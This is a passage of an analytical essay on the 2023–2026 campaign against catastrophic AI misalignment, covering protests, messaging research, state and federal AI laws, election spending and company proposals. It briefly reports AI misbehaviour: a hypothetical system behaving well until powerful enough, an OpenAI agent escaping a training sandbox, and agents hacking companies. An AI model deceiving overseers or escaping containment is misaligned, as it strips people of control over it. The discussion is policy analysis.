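Experts also disagree widely about how likely the harm is. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Bliss discusses, put the existential risk from misaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. Researchers who make such estimates warn that their figures could be wrong by several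 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts can also change as people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone was over 10 percent "within the next decade". *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported warnings of a 10 percent chance by the end of the decade, which would leave about four years instead of ten.

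The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded even though there were hardly any victims, because doctors agreed on what a beam would do to an eye. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would escape control. In that respect, misalignment is more like depleted uranium, where doubt about whether it injured people made large organizations hesitate.

Campaigners cannot count on a serious accident to settle the argument. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that safety advocates might do better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban than to prevent them. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred object that this would mean accepting serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that it would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, while a near-catastrophe might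 come too late for anyone to regain control. A dangerous system might also give no warning at all, behaving well until it was powerful enough not to need to.

### Warnings from the companies themselves

People usually believe an admission that hurts the person making it, and an executive who warns that AI could kill everyone seems to be making one. But the warning may also help the company. It makes the product sound powerful, and it may encourage governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that he understood why people might suspect a "bizarre marketing stunt", but answered that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk.

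The companies' warnings also made it harder to assign blame. The obvious targets had signed the same statement as their critics, and they employed some of the researchers most worried about misalignment. Campaigners against landmines did not face this difficulty, because mine manufacturers did not agree with them.

Employees who resign are more convincing, because they give up a well-paid job. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within a week, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry had to slow how fast it improves its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI could go very badly in two ways, one of which was that people could "lose control of the future" to it. Campaigners could now quote Coxon and the people he accused in support of slowing down, and Irreplaceable's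 *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes them together.

### PauseAI and its allies

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to demand an international halt to training the most powerful systems. Only Miller and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, came to its first British protest, held that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. ControlAI, a London group, concentrates instead on briefing legislators and encouraging the public to write to them. Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and accepted arrest.

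Some researchers became campaigners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied misalignment for two decades before it turned mainly to persuading the public and policymakers. Its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

PauseAI UK grew steadily for three years. Then, in September 2026, Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after Coxon's and Hubinger's statements and news stories about AI agents that had hacked companies. "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller said. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners took Hubinger's estimate to Downing Street that month.

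Similar warnings in 2023 did not lead to large protests, which suggests that the insiders' warnings alone do not explain the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won computing's highest award for his work on neural networks, left Google that May to speak about the dangers of AI, and the extinction statement followed within weeks. Both warnings came from eminent people and got heavy news coverage. By 2026, there were protest groups that people could join, AI agents had caused visible trouble, and many people already resented data centres and feared for their jobs. Any of these could explain why the later warnings had a larger effect, and there is no good way yet to separate their effects.

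The surge did not reach every protest. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes a small crowd outside a large technology conference on 17 September, at the height of the publicity.

### The October walkout

Irreplaceable, the non-profit behind the "Freeze AI" walkout, launched in August 2026. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labour unions. They said they wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation. On 20 October activists rallied in 50 US cities and college campuses.

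The walkout's page at first listed 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971. Irreplaceable later listed 22. At least two of them, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, focus on the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the others work on behalf of consumers, women, immigrants, students or the environment.

Irreplaceable compared its demand with the nuclear freeze movement, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons. A million people rallied for the freeze in New York's Central Park in June 1982. A few weeks before Irreplaceable, *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) had drawn lessons from the same movement. The comparison links an unfamiliar demand to a respected one and answers the objection that no country will stop first, since the nuclear freeze was supposed to be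 mutual. But Irreplaceable overstates the rally's effect when it says the rally made Washington and Moscow step back from the brink of nuclear war. Neither government adopted a freeze, and historians disagree about how much the movement influenced later arms agreements.

The walkout was much smaller than the rally in Central Park. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) describes one campus where students from several departments took part. If attendance there and outside OpenAI's office was typical, perhaps one or two thousand people joined nationally. This is a rough guess, since other sites may have drawn many more people or hardly any.

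### Two marches in London

PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports that speakers asked the government for stricter rules. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, says PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far.

Two weeks later a different group led the "March Against the Machines" along much the same route. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026) names Pull the Plug as the organizer, while Mills says Pull the Plug organized the march with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

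| Date | Event | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI protest in Britain | 2, according to its director in Foot |
| February 2026 | March past AI companies' offices in King's Cross, London | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI, outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen (KQED) |
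| 20 October 2026 | Freeze AI, State University of New York at Purchase | Dozens (News 12 Westchester) |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march, London | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) or around 1,000 (Mills) |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds (Royle and Mills) |

The two figures for 21 November may not conflict, because a reporter might describe a crowd of 900 with either one. Mills does not say who counted, and organizers tend to choose the higher number. Even the higher number is a small fraction of the tens of thousands who had signed up in September, most of whom had probably only filled in an online form.

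### What the partners signed up to

The walkout's partners plainly endorsed a freeze, but it is much less clear that they adopted misalignment as an issue. Irreplaceable opens its case with the insiders' warnings of extinction, then adds that AI companies are "already stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate, and surveilling our communities". A nurse worried about hospital software and a student worried about finding work could both support a freeze on those grounds without any opinion on whether AI will develop goals of its own.

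Protesters talked mostly about present-day concerns. Outside OpenAI, they carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Boston, organizers expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). Public safety could include misalignment, among many other topics.

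Lending its name to a one-day event is also the least an organization can do to take up a cause. If Public Citizen or National Nurses United hired someone to work on loss of control, or published its own position on it, that would be much stronger evidence that it had adopted the issue. For now they look more like allies against AI companies than new advocates on misalignment.

The December march in London had even less to do with catastrophic misalignment. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and does not mention AI escaping control. The group's *About Us* says that it is not "anti-AI" and wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be binding. Royle reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a proposed data centre. But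 one marcher's placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", so at least some people had both kinds of danger in mind.

Sterri and Skjelbred argue that it may not matter why people want AI to stop. They expect rapid automation to turn workers against AI and think that labour movements, which have members in many countries, could force governments to ban advanced AI research. The ban would protect jobs and, as a side effect, reduce the risk of extinction. They add that people who want such a ban might have reason to let automation speed up first so that workers suffer from it, though they admit this is ethically dubious. This strategy could also discredit the effort, since workers would be unlikely to trust allies who had welcomed the loss of their jobs.

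Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge a weakness that applies to the Freeze AI coalition. A government could restrict the use of AI at work while leaving companies free to keep developing more powerful systems. Unions might accept this compromise, and so might a climate group if data centres ran on clean power. People who fear misalignment would gain very little, because a system could become dangerous inside a laboratory before anyone used it to replace a worker.

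The coalition may also find it hard to attract conservatives. Most of the partners are on the American left, and the two senators quoted on the walkout's page, Bernie Sanders and Chris Murphy, vote with the Democrats. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck did sign the October 2025 statement. Algorithmic bias became a partisan issue partly because people associated it with other causes, and the same could happen to misalignment.

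The campaign's description of the problem has spread further than its membership. Murphy wrote of companies "in a blind race to build a death machine first". In Britain, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress in September that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology. Neither leads a protest group, so their words are some evidence that the campaign's framing has succeeded, although they may have been responding more to the insiders than to the protesters.

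### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Some people who want stronger rules on AI think campaigners should talk about extinction much less. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect the end of humanity to their own lives.

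The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper recommends starting from everyday worries to make AI a more important political issue and create demand for broader rules. The experience of the campaigns on children's chatbots fits this advice well. But message tests measure what people say they would do, and someone who rates a message highly may still not take part.

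A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provided evidence that people can be persuaded about the risk of extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, the two men asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent.

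The median makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the range centred on 50 percent to the next one up. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of respondents chose the same range both times. Respondents who knew the least about the subject changed their answers the most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
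|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent of them agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. By comparison, 70 percent of American voters agreed in a July 2023 poll, and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including possible social pressure to give higher numbers after the talk. They had no comparison group and measured opinions the same evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted or led anyone to act.

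Both studies can be right because they measured different things. An hour of argument may change what people believe, even if a short message about extinction doesn't move them to act. Lack of agreement was probably never the main obstacle to protest, since seventy percent of American voters already accepted the extinction statement in the year PauseAI's first British protest drew two people.

The London marches, held two weeks apart along much the same route, are a rough test of what gets people to protest. PauseAI's march, about the danger of advanced AI, drew at least as many people as Pull the Plug's march about present harms, as far as the reported sizes can be compared. This counts against the view that the subject is too frightening or remote to march about. It does not show that extinction is the better message, because the groups had different members and contacts, and PauseAI had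 just had an exceptional burst of publicity.

### The charge of distraction

A more basic objection, from critics who work on present harms, is that talk of extinction helps the AI industry. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this charge forcefully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by claiming that the evidence of harm was too weak, while AI companies draw attention to future dangers to make present ones look small, and suggest that only they can control what they have built.

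Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, but none of them observed it. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

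The order of events does not show that the warnings caused the weakening. France and Germany had another reason to want lighter rules, since they hoped to protect their own AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the March letter, lobbied for the act to cover the most general models, which is hard to explain if the letter was meant to help the industry escape regulation. Kayser-Bril's point about executives who warn of extinction and keep building is stronger, but those executives could be sincere and still refuse to stop while their rivals continue.

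Another version of the objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction may be taken from discrimination or surveillance. Joy Buolamwini has argued that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried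 about catastrophe, but they were still worried about present harms, and more so than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about biased software or lost jobs. It also gives some support to the advice in *From catastrophic to concrete*, because present harms worried people more whichever headlines they had read. But the experiments did not test how funders, editors or legislators divide their money and time. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on two causes, and a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings.

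The events of 2023 give only a partial answer. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with discrimination as well as extreme risks, and two days later ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on AI's present effects. The British government's AI summit that week was mostly about extreme risks. These examples don't show what officials and donors would have done without warnings of extinction. Comparing grant records and committee calendars from before and after the 2023 letters would be a better test, especially across countries where the warnings received different amounts of attention.

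## What the misalignment campaign has changed in law, elections and companies

People worried about catastrophic misalignment got some of the laws they wanted before they had the organizations and public support that campaigners usually need. California and New York both enacted laws on the most advanced AI models in late 2025, months before tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign. The laws therefore resulted at least partly from the work of a small group of researchers, lobbyists and sympathetic legislators, rather than from mass protest.

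### Three state bills

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its co-sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, and Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, hire independent auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

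OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, criminal penalties for lying to the state, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and so might give the public a false sense of security.

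Newsom asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of dangerous incidents. Wiener put those ideas into a second bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

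In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with one almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025). Legislators won back a few stronger provisions, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

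| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Wiener | Wiener | Bores and Gounardes |
| Main opponents | Large AI companies, investors and some Democrats in Congress | Trade groups and investors | Trade groups and investors |
| What legislators gave up | New regulator, criminal penalties, most lawsuits before harm | Independent audits | Independent audits, ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, most of the maximum fine |
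| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Newsom signed it in 2025 | Hochul signed it in 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 |

### What the narrower demand achieved

The most important concession was to replace a duty of care with a duty of disclosure. Under SB 1047, California could have sued a developer for causing a catastrophe through carelessness, even if the developer had published an honest account of its methods. Under the newer laws, a developer can be penalized mainly for hiding something or departing from its own plan, so a company that follows a weak plan and describes it truthfully faces little legal risk. New York, for example, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

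Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it dealt only with the largest models, but he later signed SB 53, which puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The cost to companies seems to have mattered more than his stated reason. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta did not fight it as they had fought SB 1047. City & State reports that the legislature had by then changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers.

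Advocates can still credibly claim to have influenced these laws. They helped write the California bills when no AI disaster or court ruling was forcing the state to act, and their influence spread as other legislators copied the text. SB 53 defines a catastrophe partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and New York's final law uses the same figures. But because legislators had already softened SB 53 for the industry, New York copied the companies' changes along with the advocates' ideas. The amendment to New York's law also adopted SB 53's revenue threshold and reduced the fines, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

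A narrow law can be a first step. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's financial regulator can demand additional reporting and charge large developers for the cost of its new AI office. California has no such charge. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law modelled on the New York and California laws. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he said Congress should be passing something similar. The Illinois law requires annual independent audits, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes broad support for the law in the legislature.

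The earlier laws probably made the Illinois one easier to pass, since companies had already accepted most of its provisions. But AI had also become visibly more dangerous by then. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, which may have persuaded legislators who would have rejected audits a year earlier.

### The industry's case

Opponents of these laws argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in each state, and that slowing American companies would help Chinese ones. The second argument is stronger against limits on releasing models than against a duty to publish a safety plan. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the federal restrictions of June 2026 could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models abroad.

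A third objection is regulatory capture, in which a rule benefits the companies it was meant to restrain, for instance because start-ups cannot afford to comply. Critics of SB 1047 worried more specifically about models that anyone can download and modify. If the original developers could be liable for what others did with these models, they might stop giving them away, which would hurt small companies that build on them.

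These concerns are reasonable, but they fit the state laws poorly. The largest developers fought SB 1047, which they would probably not have done if they had expected it to protect them, and the revenue threshold exempts start-ups from most of the duties in the later laws. The evidence is better for another kind of capture, in which companies accept regulation and then weaken it. This describes much of what happened to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

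### Influence from the inside

Experts had already influenced governments, without any new law, when organized protest about misalignment had barely begun. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose Ian Hogarth to lead a new government taskforce with £100 million in funding. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an essay on the dangers of racing to build superhuman AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and began testing companies' models.

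That October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His administration set up an American AI safety institute, and Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, became its head of AI safety.

A few experts could achieve this partly because the subject was new. Ministers had to respond quickly to ChatGPT and had hardly any staff who understood it, so people who had a worked-out view of the danger and a proposal were useful to them. Few others were paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that expertise counts for most when voters aren't watching, which usually helps business. With AI, some of the experts wanted more regulation, although many of these experts worked for AI companies or had friends who did.

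A new leader can withdraw what a predecessor granted. President Trump cancelled Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The American institute survived, but the government has renamed it twice and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Soiffer, Geltzer and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expect Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected the center's capacity and independence. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but kept it testing advanced models.

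"Security" has become the easier argument to make. Germany is setting up its own institute, and the country's National Security Council seems to have intended it mainly for cybersecurity, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Researchers had proposed a broader institute in October 2025, and a German official has since suggested that the institute's scope may expand in that direction.

Insiders also changed the companies. Researchers at the evaluation group now called METR developed the idea that a company should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own. These policies were voluntary until a state law, SB 53, made a similar document its core requirement for large developers.

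A company can still rewrite its own policy. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 allows this, but a large developer must now publish the revised policy and explain the change.

### Washington's intervention in June 2026

The Trump administration had opposed AI regulation, so its actions in the summer of 2026 surprised many people. On 2 June the president signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework", under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out what happened next:

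| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access to them |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finishes the framework but does not publish it |

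The export controls barred foreigners from using Fable, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic could not easily check the nationality of every user, which is probably why Americans lost access too. The models became available again on 1 July.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government has created one in practice, because any developer that refuses a "voluntary" request now knows what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, points out that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers because it is still secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

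Fear of hacking explains the order much better than the campaign on misalignment does. Work on the order began after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April, and the big protest sign-ups came three months later. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. If misalignment had been the main concern, the order would more likely have emphasized tests of whether a model deceives its developers or resists shutdown. The classified framework may include such tests, but outsiders can't check.

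The export controls may also stem from the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February after the company tried to negotiate terms for military use of its models. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests it was worried about powerful models in general, but Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request. Security fears probably prompted the controls, and the dispute may well have made them harsher.

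Advocates may have helped indirectly. They had argued for years that governments should test models before release, and they had helped create the institutes that knew how to do it. When the White House suddenly became worried about hacking, officials had a proposal available, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. They adopted the testing without the public rules that many advocates wanted. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as a continuation of Trump's habit of governing by personal discretion. No statute requires the system, so Trump or a successor could end it as quickly as he ended Biden's.

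### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports one tracker's count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses another tracker's total of $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules.

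| Groups | What they want | Main sources of money | General election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Democrats won and Republicans mostly lost |
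| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they targeted lost |

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, so the pro-safety side was not a grassroots movement. The money helped offset the industry's spending, but it also gave one AI company a large role in funding the campaign to regulate AI companies.

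The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the industry aims to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Bores's defeat may have frightened some of those lawmakers, but the industry did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

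In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and the candidates' party explains most of the results in the table. Public First supported candidates from both parties for similar reasons, yet its Democrats won and nearly all its Republicans lost. Most of the ten candidates who lost after the other two groups campaigned against them were also Republicans. An exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from a safely Democratic district in Los Angeles. The national swing cannot explain his defeat, though local issues might.

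Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but voters could sincerely say this and still have voted for their usual party.

The elections could still change AI law a great deal. Hashim argues that members of Congress will fear the industry's money less and predicts that early in 2027 they will pass a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing. Soiffer and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm WilmerHale, expect AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Wiener will also be in Congress, having won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi held when she opposed his first bill. But Trump can veto whatever passes. By Soiffer and colleagues' count, the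 Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto if everyone votes.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe would have to meet the same thresholds as in California, 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would check developers' models. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

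Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. That bill would also override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might become harder to stop. He considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

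Anthropic's own interests explain the draft's caution well. The government had forced two of its models off the market, so the company had an obvious reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power. That protection has some merit even for people who want strict rules, because a president could use unchecked power to punish a company he dislikes. The draft's weak standards for evaluators are harder to defend on those grounds.

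Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal form, and that the text left out some things the company would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are showing what they will settle for. Cimino also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. That promise is all the advocates have won so far, but the concession is unusually direct evidence of their influence because it came within days and answered one of their specific complaints. They needed only a few specialists who could read a bill quickly and whose opinion mattered to the company.

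### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that AI developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. Developers could raise the limit as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

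OpenAI's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Without those details, the proposal commits OpenAI to very little. It is still a notable success for the campaign's framing, because the heads of a leading developer now describe loss of human control as a reason to limit what they build.

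An incident at OpenAI probably did more than the protests to prompt the proposal for shared limits. In September one of the company's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for training, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would make rivals stop too, so OpenAI would not lose ground the next time it paused, and the proposal therefore serves the company's interest as well as the public's. The autumn's resignations, protests and election results may have added pressure, but they came so close together that their effects cannot be separated.

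The proposal is harder to interpret because Brockman is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. He could consistently want strict limits on all developers and still oppose separate state rules. OpenAI's support for a federal law with an independent inspector and penalties would be much better evidence than this proposal that the company had changed its position.

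## AI risks without a comparable campaign

Protest groups, wealthy donors and state laws now address catastrophic misalignment, but some other dangers that worry the same researchers have hardly any organized advocacy. Explaining why some causes succeed requires studying the neglected ones too. For example, even if every AI issue with a campaign had identifiable victims, that would be a weak explanation for the campaigns if most neglected issues had such victims as well.

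Charli Carpenter makes a similar point in the Duck of Minerva post previewing her book. She writes that publicity about successful campaigns hides the many issues that organizations never took up. For example, HIV and SARS became prominent health causes, while pneumonia gets much less attention. Pneumonia kills far more people than SARS did, so the number of deaths cannot explain the difference.

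Which risks lack a campaign depends on the date of the comparison, because organizations change their minds about what to campaign on. In 2024, researchers still described AI that recommends targets for a person to approve as a neglected subject, but by late 2026 it had a sizeable campaign, so it is now a case of late adoption. Two other risks, the gradual loss of human influence and the use of AI to seize power, still seem to have no comparable campaign, although small groups are easy to miss.

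### Targets that a person approves

Armies use AI decision-support systems to sort intelligence and suggest targets, which an officer then approves or rejects. The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. According to *Military AI Governance* (Liu, 2024), developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then used sources such as intercepted messages and social media to estimate how likely other people were to be members.

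Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* cites reports that the system had an error margin of 10 percent and that officers did not have to check why it had flagged someone. If the error margin is the share of flagged people who were not militants, an officer who approved every name would wrongly approve one in ten. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist and says that analysts check each target independently.

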